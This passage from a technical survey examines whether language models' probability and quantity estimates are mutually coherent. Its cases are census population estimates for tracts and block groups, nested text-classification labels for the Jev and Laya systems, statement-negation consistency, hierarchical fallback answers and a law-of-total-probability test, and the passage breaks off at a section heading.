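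Settings with more coherence error also tended to have less accurate tract estimates (a rank correlation of 0.83). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a bad tract estimate increases both the tract's error and the gap between its estimate and the sum of its block-group estimates. Estimates can also be coherent without being accurate. Multiplying each area's land area by the county's average population density gives estimates that add up exactly but miss the tract populations by a median of 62%.

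The incoherence can change conclusions as well as totals. Median incomes can't be summed, so Shah and colleagues instead listed the ten poorest tracts twice, once from each model's tract answers and once from its block-group answers. For both gpt-6.1-sol and grok-4.7 at low effort, the two lists differed by one tract, whereas the census data give the same ten either way. Inaccuracy mattered more here, because three of the ten tracts on each model's tract-level list were not among the poorest ten in the census.

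The second study covered 300 tracts and 964 block groups and scored the answers against exact 2020 Census counts of people and housing units. Shah and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules before querying any model. They asked each question three times in three of the earlier settings: gpt-5.4 with no reasoning, and gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-6-luna at low effort.

The median coherence errors ranged from 16.0 to 28.6%, while 97.5% of the simulated coherent models stayed below thresholds of 6.0 to 11.2%. The errors are larger than in the first study partly because the sample included every tract with six or seven block groups and many with only one. Among tracts with two to five block groups, the sizes used in the first study, gpt-6.1-sol's median error was 12.1%, almost exactly the same as before.

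The sum of the block-group estimates rose relative to the tract estimate as the number of block groups grew, as predicted in the plan. The table gives the median signed error for population, which is positive when the block-group estimates sum to more than the tract estimate.

| Block groups in tract | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-6-luna | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
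| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

### Shrinkage toward a typical size

Shah and colleagues attribute this pattern to shrinkage. An estimator with little information about a particular area can improve its estimate by moving it towards the typical size for areas of that kind. But if it does so separately for each area, the estimates for the smaller areas generally won't sum to the estimate for the larger area that contains them.

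Suppose a county's typical tract has 3,600 people, its typical block group has 1,200, and an estimator always gives the midpoint between an area's true population and the typical population for that type of area. For a tract of 6,000 people split into six equal block groups, it gives 4,800 for the tract and 1,100 for each block group, so the block group estimates add up to 6,600.

| Block groups | True tract population | Tract estimate | Sum of block-group estimates | Signed coherence error |
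|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2,550 | 1,350 | −47% |
| 2 | 2,600 | 3,100 | 2,500 | −19% |
| 3 | 4,200 | 3,900 | 3,900 | 0% |
| 6 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 6,600 | +38% |

The sum of the estimates for $k$ block groups includes half the typical block-group size (600 people) $k$ times, while the tract estimate includes half the typical tract size (1,800 people) once. The gap is therefore $600k - 1{,}800$ people, whatever the true populations are. It is zero at three block groups, because three typical block groups add up to one typical tract, and it grows by 600 people with each further block group.

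The models' answers did shrink in this way. In the first study, a tenfold difference in true population between block groups became about a fourfold difference in gpt-6.1-sol's estimates and a 2.2-fold difference in grok-4.7's. Shah and colleagues then replaced each of gpt-6.1-sol's block-group answers with the value that its average rate of shrinkage would predict. The sums of these values overshot the tract estimates by 20% in tracts with four block groups and 35% in tracts with five. The sums of the real answers overshot by 20% and 33%. Only two tracts had five block groups, which weakens this evidence. For grok-4.7 in tracts with two block groups, shrinkage predicted a shortfall of 1%, but the real shortfall was 13%.

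The models did not shrink their estimates too much. When gpt-6.1-sol estimated one block group's population at ten times another's, the true populations differed by a factor of only about four, so more shrinkage would have suited its limited knowledge. Shah and colleagues call the statistic behind this comparison a "calibration slope", but it describes the spread of the point estimates, not the calibration of stated probabilities.

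Other kinds of estimate show similar shrinkage. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the typical model switched from one to the other at around two million. When the true quantities differed tenfold, the models' answers differed only three- to sixfold. However, this trend explained only about 17% of the variation in the models' average errors from question to question. Many of the census models' errors about particular places may likewise be unrelated to typical sizes.

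### Whether a rational estimator would add up

Incoherent point estimates do not prove that a model's beliefs are irrational. A point estimate reduces a range of possibilities to one number, and the experimenters asked for a "best" number without saying whether that meant the mean, the median or something else. As with the two bird genera in the previous section, means based on the same information must add up, but medians need not. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two independent quantities that have the same skewed distribution. Each has a median of 1.678, so the medians sum to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672. A forecaster who correctly reported these medians would have a coherence error of 8.6%.

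That could account for some of the shortfall in tracts with two block groups, but it explains the rest poorly. Beliefs about population are probably skewed in the same direction as in the example, because a block group can have several times the typical number of residents but can't have fewer than zero. The parts should then sum to less than the whole, but in tracts with six or seven block groups they summed to between 24% and 44% more.

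A better defence of the models is that each prompt gave them different information. The tract prompt omitted the number of block groups in the tract, and each block-group prompt omitted any description of the neighbouring block groups. In the invented county, every estimate could be sensible given the information available for it, and the estimates still wouldn't add up.

Regression results support this defence. Shah and colleagues predicted the population of one area at a time from the kind of information in the prompts, using regressions fitted to data on the other areas in the county. When given typical size plus land area, location or the community's name, the regressions had coherence errors of 12.3 to 16.8%. They also fell short in tracts with two block groups and overshot in tracts with five. The best language models had coherence errors of 12.0 to 13.4% and similar accuracy. Their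 incoherence is therefore about what a competent estimator would produce when estimating one area at a time.

Missing information does not seem to be the whole explanation, because supplying it did not help every model. When the prompts in a further test stated how many block groups the tract had, the coherence error fell from 12.0% to 9.7% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 17.2% to 12.0% for gpt-6-luna, but rose from 15.3% to 19.8% for gpt-5.4. Quoting the model's own tract estimate in each block-group prompt helped none of the three. Gpt-5.4 divided the quoted total by about three, the county's average number of block groups per tract, regardless of how many the tract had.

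Inconsistent estimates are harder to explain away for tracts with a single block group, because the tract and the block group are the same land with the same residents. Nothing has to be summed, and the difference between means and medians doesn't matter. The two prompts gave the same coordinates and land area, and differed only in the type of area, the code and the description. Across the 60 such tracts in the second study, the models gave lower populations when the prompt called the area a block group, by a median of 17% for gpt-6.1-sol, 27% for gpt-6-luna and 29% for gpt-5.4. The results for housing units were the same.

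The models evidently did not recall the published counts, since a recalled number would be the same under either name. All three could give Cook County's exact 2020 population, but almost none of their answers for tracts or block groups matched the census, and those answers depended on the label. These 60 areas had a median population of 1,526. When they were labeled block groups, the median answer was 1,228 from gpt-6.1-sol and 1,220 from gpt-6-luna, close to the county's block-group median of 1,218. Gpt-5.4 made the opposite error, with block-group answers near the truth and tract answers that were much too high.

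The models' differing estimates could still be reasonable, because the label is informative. Under the Census Bureau's criteria, 1,526 people is close to the minimum for a tract but well within the range for a block group, so someone who did not realise that the two areas coincide would reasonably guess higher for the tract. Repeating the test with prompts that say the tract has only one block group would show whether this explains the difference. Either way, users face the same problem, because the model's estimate for a place depends substantially on what they call it.

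Shah and colleagues did not ask the models for ranges or probabilities, so their study cannot show whether the models were calibrated. A model that answered 1,228 for a block group might have assigned 1,526 a fairly high probability or almost none.

### Repairing the estimates

Statisticians met this problem long before language models, because separate forecasts for a company's products and regions rarely sum to the forecast for its total sales. In *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2011) proposed combining independent forecasts from all levels. Such adjustments are called reconciliation, and according to the review *Forecast reconciliation* (2024), they improve accuracy as well as coherence.

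Shah and colleagues tried two simple versions. Reconciliation by averaging replaces the tract estimate with the mean of that estimate and the block-group sum, then scales the block groups to match:

$$\tilde y_p = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat y_p + S_p), \qquad \tilde y_c = \hat y_c\,\frac{\tilde y_p}{S_p}$$

In the invented tract with six block groups, the estimates of 4,800 and 6,600 average to 5,700, which is much closer to the true population of 6,000 than the tract estimate was. The other version uses the block-group sum as the tract estimate and leaves the block-group estimates unchanged.

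In the first study, averaging lowered the median tract error in all nine settings, by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Only three of these improvements were statistically distinguishable from zero, and the nine results are not independent because all the settings used the same 30 tracts. The second study allowed a better comparison on about half of its tracts. The table gives the median error for population on a logarithmic scale, where 0.18 means a typical answer is off by a factor of 1.2.

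| Method | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-6-luna | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracts** | | | |
| Original estimate | 0.180 | 0.276 | 0.292 |
| Mean of 12 tract estimates | 0.178 | 0.263 | 0.264 |
| All levels in one call | 0.175 | 0.256 | 0.280 |
| Reconciliation by averaging | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.189 |
| Block-group sum | 0.129 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Number of block groups only | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.224 |
| **Block groups** | | | |
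| Original estimate | 0.179 | 0.278 | 0.268 |
| All levels in one call | 0.235 | 0.355 | 0.302 |
| Reconciliation by averaging | 0.208 | 0.286 | 0.270 |

Asking gpt-6.1-sol for a tract's population 12 times and averaging the answers barely helped, because averaging removes only the random part of the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same with Fermi problems, where averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Asking about the block groups adds information, and summing those estimates was more accurate than averaging the 12 tract estimates, even though it took only about ten calls per tract.

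Some of that new information is the number of block groups. To measure its contribution, Shah and colleagues divided each model's estimate for the whole county by the county's 4,002 block groups and multiplied the result by the number in the tract. This crude rule did worse than summing the block-group estimates for all three models, so the individual estimates were useful too. But the rule did better than the original tract estimates from gpt-6-luna and gpt-5.4, which suggests that much of the improvement for those two came from the count alone.

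Averaging can make block-group estimates less accurate, because a poor tract estimate can distort good estimates of its parts. In the invented tract with one block group, averaging would move the block-group estimate from 1,350 to 1,950, when the true figure is 1,500. In the second study, it raised gpt-6.1-sol's block-group error from 0.179 to 0.208. Taking the sum avoids this problem and was about as accurate for tracts, so it is the better choice here.

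The advantage may be smaller elsewhere. The sample contained an unusually large share of tracts with one, six or seven block groups, where shrinkage should distort the tract estimate most. Shah and colleagues also describe the comparison of simple methods as exploratory. The more elaborate correction they had specified in advance passed only one of its 12 tests against those methods. Still, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*. Estimates built up from subpopulations often beat direct ones, a pattern they call the "macro fallacy".

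The most obvious fix, asking for a tract and all its block groups in one call, made the answers add up almost every time, although the prompt did not ask for that. But in the first study, block-group estimates became less accurate in four of the five settings tested this way, with gpt-5.4's median error rising from 29.7% to 38.2%. In the second study, they became less accurate for all three models. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, likewise found that adjusting probabilities afterwards worked better than changing the prompts.

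The models made their answers add up by choosing a total for the tract and dividing it among the block groups, often in proportion to land area. Land area is a poor guide to population where one block group contains apartment towers and the next contains a park. In the first study, none of the five settings produced a more accurate division of the total than an equal split. Coherent answers from a single call may therefore show only that the model can divide a total, which supports DanRKAlex's choice of separate sessions.

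## Broad categories and specific labels in text classification

When software sorts text into nested categories, the probability of a broad category should equal the combined probability of the specific labels within it. A company might sort customer messages by department, such as banking, and then by type of request, such as paying a bill. If the probability for banking differs from the combined probability of all the banking requests, where a message goes can depend on whether the software chooses a department first or chooses directly among all the request types.

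Two studies from September 2026 tested whether such probabilities are consistent with one another. Both tested Jev, a model TypeSafe AI launched that month, and one also tested Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters. Both systems take a text and a question with a list of permitted answers, and return a probability for each answer rather than generating text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) calls Jev's training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", but TypeSafe has not published the model's architecture.

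Jev does well when answering questions separately. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), by Deußer and colleagues, tested it on 37 public datasets. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), that evaluation found Jev's probabilities well calibrated when it chose among listed options, but its yes-or-no probabilities needed an adjusted threshold. These results don't show whether its answers to related questions are consistent.

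Jev also returns a "confidence" score, which is easy to mistake for a probability. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains that the score is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. For one tennis question, discussed below, Jev's highest probability was 0.71 but its "confidence" was 0.64. A benchmark that used "confidence" to measure calibration would get the wrong result.

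### Three questions about one text

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, ran both systems on 2,500 English texts from three datasets with labels at two levels.

| Dataset | Texts | Broad categories | Specific labels | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 500 | 6 | 50 | Factual questions, sorted by type of answer |
| CLINC150 | 1,000 | 10 | 150 | Requests to a virtual assistant |
| MASSIVE | 1,000 | 18 | 60 | Commands to a voice assistant |

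For each text, Joy asked three types of question:

- The category question offers all the broad categories. Write $u(k)$ for the probability of category $k$.
- The direct question offers all the specific labels. Write $p(c)$ for the probability of label $c$.
- The conditional question tells the system to assume that the text belongs to category $k$, and offers only the labels in that category. Write $v_k(c)$ for the probability of label $c$. Joy asked this question once for every category, including the wrong ones.

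That makes 36,000 questions for each system. If $C_k$ is the set of labels in category $k$, probability theory links the answers in two ways:

$$u(k)=\sum_{c\in C_k}p(c), \qquad\qquad p(c)=u(k)\,v_k(c)\ \text{ for each } c \in C_k$$

Under the sum rule, a category's probability equals the sum of its labels' probabilities. Under the product rule, a label's probability equals the probability of its category times the probability of the label within that category. A system that satisfies the product rule for every label also satisfies the sum rule, because the conditional probabilities within a category add up to 1. But a system can satisfy the sum rule and still violate the product rule, by dividing a category's probability among its labels in proportions that don't match its conditional probabilities.

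One of the TREC questions is "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" The correct label is "distance", in the category "Numeric".

| Probability | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric, from the category question | 0.710 | 0.966 |
| Numeric, summed from the direct question | 0.828 | 0.003 |
| Distance, from the direct question | 0.828 | 0.0001 |
| Distance, assuming Numeric | 1.000 | 0.984 |
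| Distance, from the product rule | 0.710 | 0.951 |

Laya gave almost all the probability to "number" when choosing among six categories. With 50 labels, it gave 94% to "sport". Jev ranked "distance" highest in both cases, but gave it a higher probability than the category that contains it.

To measure the disagreement, Joy used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of category probabilities:

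$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k\Big|\,u(k)-\sum_{c\in C_k}p(c)\Big|$$

This is the share of probability that would have to move between categories to make the two sets equal, so 0 means exact agreement and 1 means no overlap. For the tennis question, it is 0.17 for Jev and 0.97 for Laya.

### Dividing the decision into steps

There are two ways to get a specific label from the answers to the category and conditional questions. Stepwise choice picks the most probable category, then the most probable label within it. Full combination multiplies $u(k)$ by $v_k(c)$ for every label $c$ in every category $k$ and picks the label with the largest product.

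Joy gives an invented example in which stepwise choice and full combination disagree. One category has a probability of 0.55, and its best label has a conditional probability of 0.51. The other category has a probability of 0.45, and its best label has a conditional probability of 0.90. Stepwise choice picks the label in the more probable category, whose overall probability is 0.55 × 0.51 ≈ 0.28. Full combination picks the other label, whose overall probability is 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405. The two methods would disagree in the same way for a perfectly coherent system, so their disagreement is not evidence of incoherence. A system is incoherent when the combined probabilities differ from those it gives in answer to the direct question.

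The table gives Joy's main results. Disagreement is the average total variation at the category level, and the accuracies are for specific labels.

| Dataset and system | Disagreement | Direct accuracy | Stepwise accuracy | Combined accuracy | Direct ECE | Combined ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, Jev | 0.219 | 72.2% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| CLINC150, Jev | 0.349 | 91.0% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 0.020 | 0.048 |
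| MASSIVE, Jev | 0.257 | 83.3% | 65.9% | 66.9% | 0.036 | 0.061 |
| TREC, Laya | 0.424 | 28.8% | 33.4% | 34.4% | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| CLINC150, Laya | 0.587 | 23.1% | 33.9% | 44.4% | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| MASSIVE, Laya | 0.689 | 23.8% | 32.9% | 33.0% | 0.046 | 0.124 |

Both systems were far from coherent. Run-to-run noise explains little of Jev's disagreement, because repeating an identical direct question moved only 2 to 4% of its probability. Joy did not repeat identical questions with Laya.

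Dividing the decision had opposite effects on the two systems. On CLINC150, full combination lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Changes on the other datasets were smaller but in the same directions. Jev was more accurate than Laya throughout, even at its worst.

Jev's losses came mostly from the category question. On CLINC150, it chose the right category for only 68.3% of the texts, but its direct answers gave the right label for 91.0%. A right label implies the right category, so the direct answers also identified the category at least 91.0% of the time. On MASSIVE, it chose the right category for 72.9% of the texts, while its direct answers identified the category for at least 83.3%. On both datasets, asking Jev for the specific label and looking up its category would have been more accurate than asking for the category.

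One CLINC150 request reads "can you help me pay my electricity bill". When asked directly, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. CLINC150 puts that label in the "banking" category, but when asked for the category, Jev favoured "utility" and gave "banking" a probability of zero. Full combination therefore gave "pay bill" a probability of zero, and its top label was "calculator".

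"Utility" is a reasonable category for an electricity bill to anyone who doesn't know how the dataset uses the word. The category question listed only the category names, without the labels inside them, so it gave Jev no indication that paying bills counted as banking. A genus belongs to its family by definition, but one research team chose how to group these requests. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect missing information, as with the census prompts that omitted the number of block groups. Both systems were most consistent on TREC, where each specific label included the name of its category, although TREC also has the fewest categories. Repeating the test with each category's labels listed in the category question would show how much the missing information matters.

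Laya did poorly when asked directly for the label. On TREC it chose the right category 89.2% of the time, compared with 76.6% for Jev, but the right label only 28.8% of the time. Dividing the decision gave it fewer options to compare at once. On CLINC150, full combination corrected 337 of Laya's wrong answers but changed 124 of its 231 right answers to wrong ones.

In the census study, summing the parts was usually more accurate than asking about the whole. Joy's results suggest that this is not a general rule. On CLINC150 and MASSIVE, Jev's specific answers were a better guide to the category than its category answers, but Laya's category answers contained information that its specific answers lacked.

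Higher accuracy did not always bring better calibration. On MASSIVE, full combination raised Laya's accuracy from 23.8% to 33.0%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.046 to 0.124. Its direct answers had a low ECE because they were usually wrong and Laya gave them suitably low probabilities. Its Brier score, which also depends on accuracy, still improved, from 0.884 to 0.841. (Joy's version sums the squared errors over all the labels, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

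### What else changed between the questions

Joy's comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing a decision, because the wording, the number of options and their order also changed. To test order alone, Joy took 30 texts from each dataset and shuffled the options of the direct question four times. Laya's chosen label changed in 62 to 77% of the comparisons, and about half of its probability moved to other labels. Jev's choice changed in 20% of the comparisons on TREC and 6% on the other two datasets. Much of Laya's apparent incoherence between levels may therefore be the same instability that appears when the options of a single question are reordered.

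The number of options matters for another reason. Laya's documentation warns about questions with many options, and Joy had to raise the default input limit because it would have cut off the longer lists. Laya also adjusts its probabilities with a setting called temperature, which depends on the number of options. If $z_i$ is a model's raw score for option $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability is

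$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the leading options, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. Laya uses a temperature of about 1.9 for two options, 1.8 for three to five, 1.0 for six to ten and 0.5 for more than ten. On CLINC150, the category question has ten options and the direct question has 150, so Laya uses about 1.0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

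Changing the temperature applied to the labels can create incoherence on its own. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one category has three labels with probabilities of 0.2 each, for a total of 0.6, and another has a single label with 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares each label's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The three labels then total 0.43, and the single label has 0.57. If the category question still gives 0.6 and 0.4, each category's probability differs by 0.17 between the two methods, and the second category is more probable according to the labels.

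Temperature can't explain all of Laya's improvement, though. It never changes which option ranks first within a question, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of direct answers or stepwise choices. Yet Laya's stepwise choices were more accurate than its direct answers, by 4.6 points on TREC, 10.8 on CLINC150 and 9.1 on MASSIVE. Temperature could affect only the further gain from full combination, which was large only on CLINC150.

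### Statements and their negations

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) avoided the problem of unfamiliar categories by defining every label in every question. It used 160 items, each with three labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of them, the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, the task is to decide whether passages from a medical paper support the answer yes, no or maybe.

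For each item and each of the three labels $X$, the researchers asked whether the item's label is $X$, whether it is not $X$, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked once per item which label applies. They put the same questions to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and recorded both token probabilities and stated probabilities for Qwen.

The probabilities of "the label is $X$" and "the label is not $X$" should sum to 1. On average, the sum was off by 0.064 for Jev, 0.293 for Qwen's token probabilities and 0.122 for Qwen's stated probabilities. Jev's average error is about five times its noise floor. The gap between Jev and Qwen's token probabilities was just as large where they nearly agreed on "the label is $X$" (errors of 0.028 and 0.257), so Jev does not do better only because it gives more extreme probabilities, which leave less room for error.

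Qwen's token probabilities implied "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For the label "entailment", they averaged 0.11 for the statement and only 0.42 for its negation. Its stated probabilities more often implied "yes" to both (47 pairs) than "no" to both (10 pairs). The same model can thus be incoherent in opposite directions depending on how an experimenter extracts its probabilities, so the results of a benchmark that uses only one extraction method partly reflect that method.

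The stated probabilities were closer to coherent partly because they were crude. Seventy per cent of them were either 0.95 or 0.05, and a model that writes 0.95 for a statement and 0.05 for its negation satisfies the rule exactly. Stated probabilities broke the rule by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's (12% of pairs against 19%), but their violations were much larger.

When asked about the three labels separately, Jev gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's token probabilities summed to only 0.71. Li and colleagues traced such errors to particular questions by using the fact that exactly one of three labels applies. The statement "the label is $X$" is therefore true for a third of the labels, and its negation for two thirds, so a coherent system's probabilities for them must average one third and two thirds, whatever the right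 answers are.

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is it one of the other two? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not tested |

Jev's main error is assigning too high a probability to "yes" when asked whether a single label applies. Its average of 0.380 exceeds the true average by 0.047, so its probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14 instead of 1. This is both a calibration error and an incoherence, and the researchers could measure it without knowing the correct labels. It would not appear in a test that asks only which label applies, because those probabilities always sum to 1.

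Rescaling the separate probabilities to sum to 1 does not bring them closer to Jev's probabilities in the "which label" question. The average difference was 0.091 before rescaling and 0.096 afterwards. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different forms of question in one decision rule. When exactly one label can apply, a user should ask which one applies.

Some of the violations may come from wording. "Not $X$" and "one of the other two" describe the same event, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060, about as far as its probabilities for a statement and its negation were from summing to 1. The comparison also covers only one language model, with its reasoning switched off. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for two complementary events summed to almost exactly 1.

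### Falling back on a broader answer

When labels are nested, a system that has low confidence in a specific label can give the broader category instead. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) describes a procedure that starts with a classifier's most probable specific label and climbs the hierarchy until the classifier's confidence reaches a chosen threshold. For example, a classifier with low confidence in "golden retriever" might answer "dog".

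Language models usually don't give a broader answer when they are unsure of the specific one, unless a user or a procedure makes them. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. It gave a different day each time, but always the correct year, 1958. To measure such knowledge, they built a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail, such as a town, its county and its country. They sampled several answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2 models and had a model state what the answers had in common.

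When PaLM 2 answered normally, accepting the broader answers raised its measured accuracy by only about 5 points, because it nearly always gave a specific answer. When its answers were combined, the gain was nearly 20 points. For the medium-sized model, combining answers reduced errors from 50% to between 35% and 37%, about the same as allowing it to say "I don't know". But with combined answers the model declined to answer only 7% of the time, compared with 20% when it could say "I don't know", and about 20% of its answers were correct at a broader level.

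Broad answers are also easier to guess. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model could say "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. A benchmark therefore has to give broad answers less credit, or a model could score well by being vague. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how much a claim narrows the possibilities. If $N$ things of the relevant kind exist and the claim is true of $n$ of them, its information is

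$$I = 1-\frac{\log n}{\log N}$$

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" scores 0.28, and "is a person" scores zero.

Goren and colleagues use this measure to test a fallback for longer texts. A model writes an answer, splits it into single claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, it writes more general versions and states its confidence in those too. The procedure keeps the most specific version above the threshold, and the model rewrites the text from the claims that remain.

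Across five models, this produced fewer errors than deleting the doubtful claims when both retained the same amount of information. Averaged across all levels of retained information, the error rate fell by 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on other subjects. Stated probabilities also worked better than token probabilities for this purpose. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found a similar trade-off on short factual questions and showed that fine-tuning can teach a model to adjust its level of detail by itself.

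The fallback depends on accurate probabilities at both levels. If the probability of the specific label is too high, the system gives a wrong specific answer when it should have fallen back. If the probability of the category is too high, the system falls back to a category that is wrong too often, and if it is too low, the system gives up an answer it could have kept. An incoherent system may even become less confident when it falls back to the broader category. For the tennis question, moving from "distance" to "Numeric" would lower Jev's probability from 0.83 to 0.71.

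In Joy's study, Jev's calibration was worse for categories than for specific labels on every dataset. On CLINC150, its ECE was 0.137 for categories and 0.020 for specific labels. Asking for the category separately and falling back to that answer would therefore replace a fairly reliable probability with a less reliable one. Laya showed the reverse on TREC, with an ECE of 0.033 for categories and 0.203 for specific labels.

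Summing the probabilities of the specific labels guarantees coherence, but the sums can still be miscalibrated when the top label is calibrated, and ECE normally checks only the top label. *Confident AI* (2022) notes that the sums are reliable if every label's probability is calibrated. Suppose a system gives 0.5 to "pay bill", 0.3 to "transfer" and 0.2 to "calculator", for a banking total of 0.8. If "pay bill" is right half the time, the top label is calibrated. But if "transfer" is right 10% of the time and "calculator" 40%, banking is right 60% of the time rather than the predicted 80%.

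A designer also needs to check calibration separately on the texts where the system falls back to the broad category. These are the difficult texts, so the system can be overconfident on them even if it is calibrated over all texts. Suppose it gives the category a probability of 0.9 for each of 1,000 messages and is right for 900, which is perfect calibration. It gives a specific label for 800 of these messages, and its category is right for 776 of them. It falls back on the other 200, where its category is right for only 124, or 62%, despite the stated probability of 0.9.

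Goren and colleagues avoid incoherence by instructing the model to give a more general claim at least as much confidence as the specific claim that implies it. This keeps the probabilities in order but doesn't make them accurate. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model wrote a biography of an American football player. Of the claims that met a 95% confidence threshold, 46% were wrong, and at a 99% threshold, 18% were wrong.

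The researchers therefore also propose choosing the threshold from data, by checking a model's claims on sample prompts and finding the threshold at which the error rate meets a target. In their tests, the error rate on new prompts was close to the target on average. With this method, the stated probabilities only need to rank claims well, because the checked claims are used for calibration. But the method controls the error rate for all claims together, so broader claims could still be wrong more often than the target if specific ones are wrong less often.

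## Probabilities split across possible causes and subpopulations

The rule that links a category to its labels also applies to an event with several possible causes. Suppose a car won't start because of either a flat battery or a broken starter motor, and a mechanic puts the chance of a flat battery at 70%. Jump leads would start the car 90% of the time if the battery is flat, but only 10% of the time if the starter motor is broken. The overall chance that the jump leads work is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. In general, if exactly one of the states $z_1, \dots, z_K$ holds, the law of total probability requires that

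$$P(X)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(z_k)\,P(X\mid z_k)$$

A mechanic who gave these figures but put the overall chance at 80% would have incoherent beliefs. The formula also works for a population, where the states are groups of people, $P(z_k)$ is a group's share of the population, and $P(X\mid z_k)$ is the share of that group who hold some opinion.

### Inferring a hidden state from records

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models obey this law when they have to infer the probabilities of the hidden states from evidence. The study was prompted by Scientist AI, a system proposed by the organisation LawZero, which would answer some questions by averaging over possible explanations. LawZero's training method penalises inconsistent probabilities, and Potash wanted to know how consistent models are without that training.

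One test item is about an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The prompt states that 30% of such claims are true, that 65% of news sources are careful, and that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. It also gives the sources' track records and three current reports, one predicting that the plant will close and two that it will stay open. The hidden state is whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful.

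The model answers five questions about these records, each in a separate call. The correct answers are:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |

These probabilities satisfy the law of total probability, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The Gazette reported that the plant would stay open, so closure is less likely if the Gazette is careful.

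Potash combines a model's last four answers in the same way to get an indirect estimate, $D$, and compares it with the direct answer $\hat P(X)$. The residual is the difference in log-odds:

$$r=\ln\frac{\hat P(X)}{1-\hat P(X)}-\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$$

For the mechanic who said 80% when the other figures implied 66%, the residual is 0.72. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Because a probability of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, Potash limited all probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

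The other items follow the same plan with different hidden states:

- In fault diagnosis, the model reads an inspection log for a machine and estimates the chance that it will fail within 30 days. The hidden state is which of three faults the machine has.
- In linked claims, several statements must all be true, such as that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and that it publishes a certain author. The claims come from a fact-checking dataset called HoVer, with invented names so that models can't answer from memory. The hidden state is either whether the linking statement is true or whether a source is careful.
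- In causal tables, the model estimates what would happen if someone imposed a treatment. The hidden state is a background factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

One causal item describes 500 batteries from two production lines. Technicians used slow charging mostly on the newer line's batteries, which held their capacity better.

| Production line | Batteries | Charged slowly | Of those, kept their capacity |
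|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 221 | 108 | 22 (20.4%) |
| Newer | 279 | 233 | 182 (78.1%) |

Of the 341 slowly charged batteries, 204 kept their capacity, or 59.8%. That overstates the effect of slow charging because so many of these batteries came from the better line. If a technician slowly charged a battery chosen at random, the chance that it would keep its capacity would be 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526. This weighting by the background factor, here the line, is called the back-door adjustment.

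The causal items always give exact numbers. The other three kinds also have a version that uses words instead of numbers, such as "correct only somewhat more often than a coin flip" for a careless source. The model then has to choose its own numbers, but its answers should still be consistent with one another.

### How far the models disagreed with themselves

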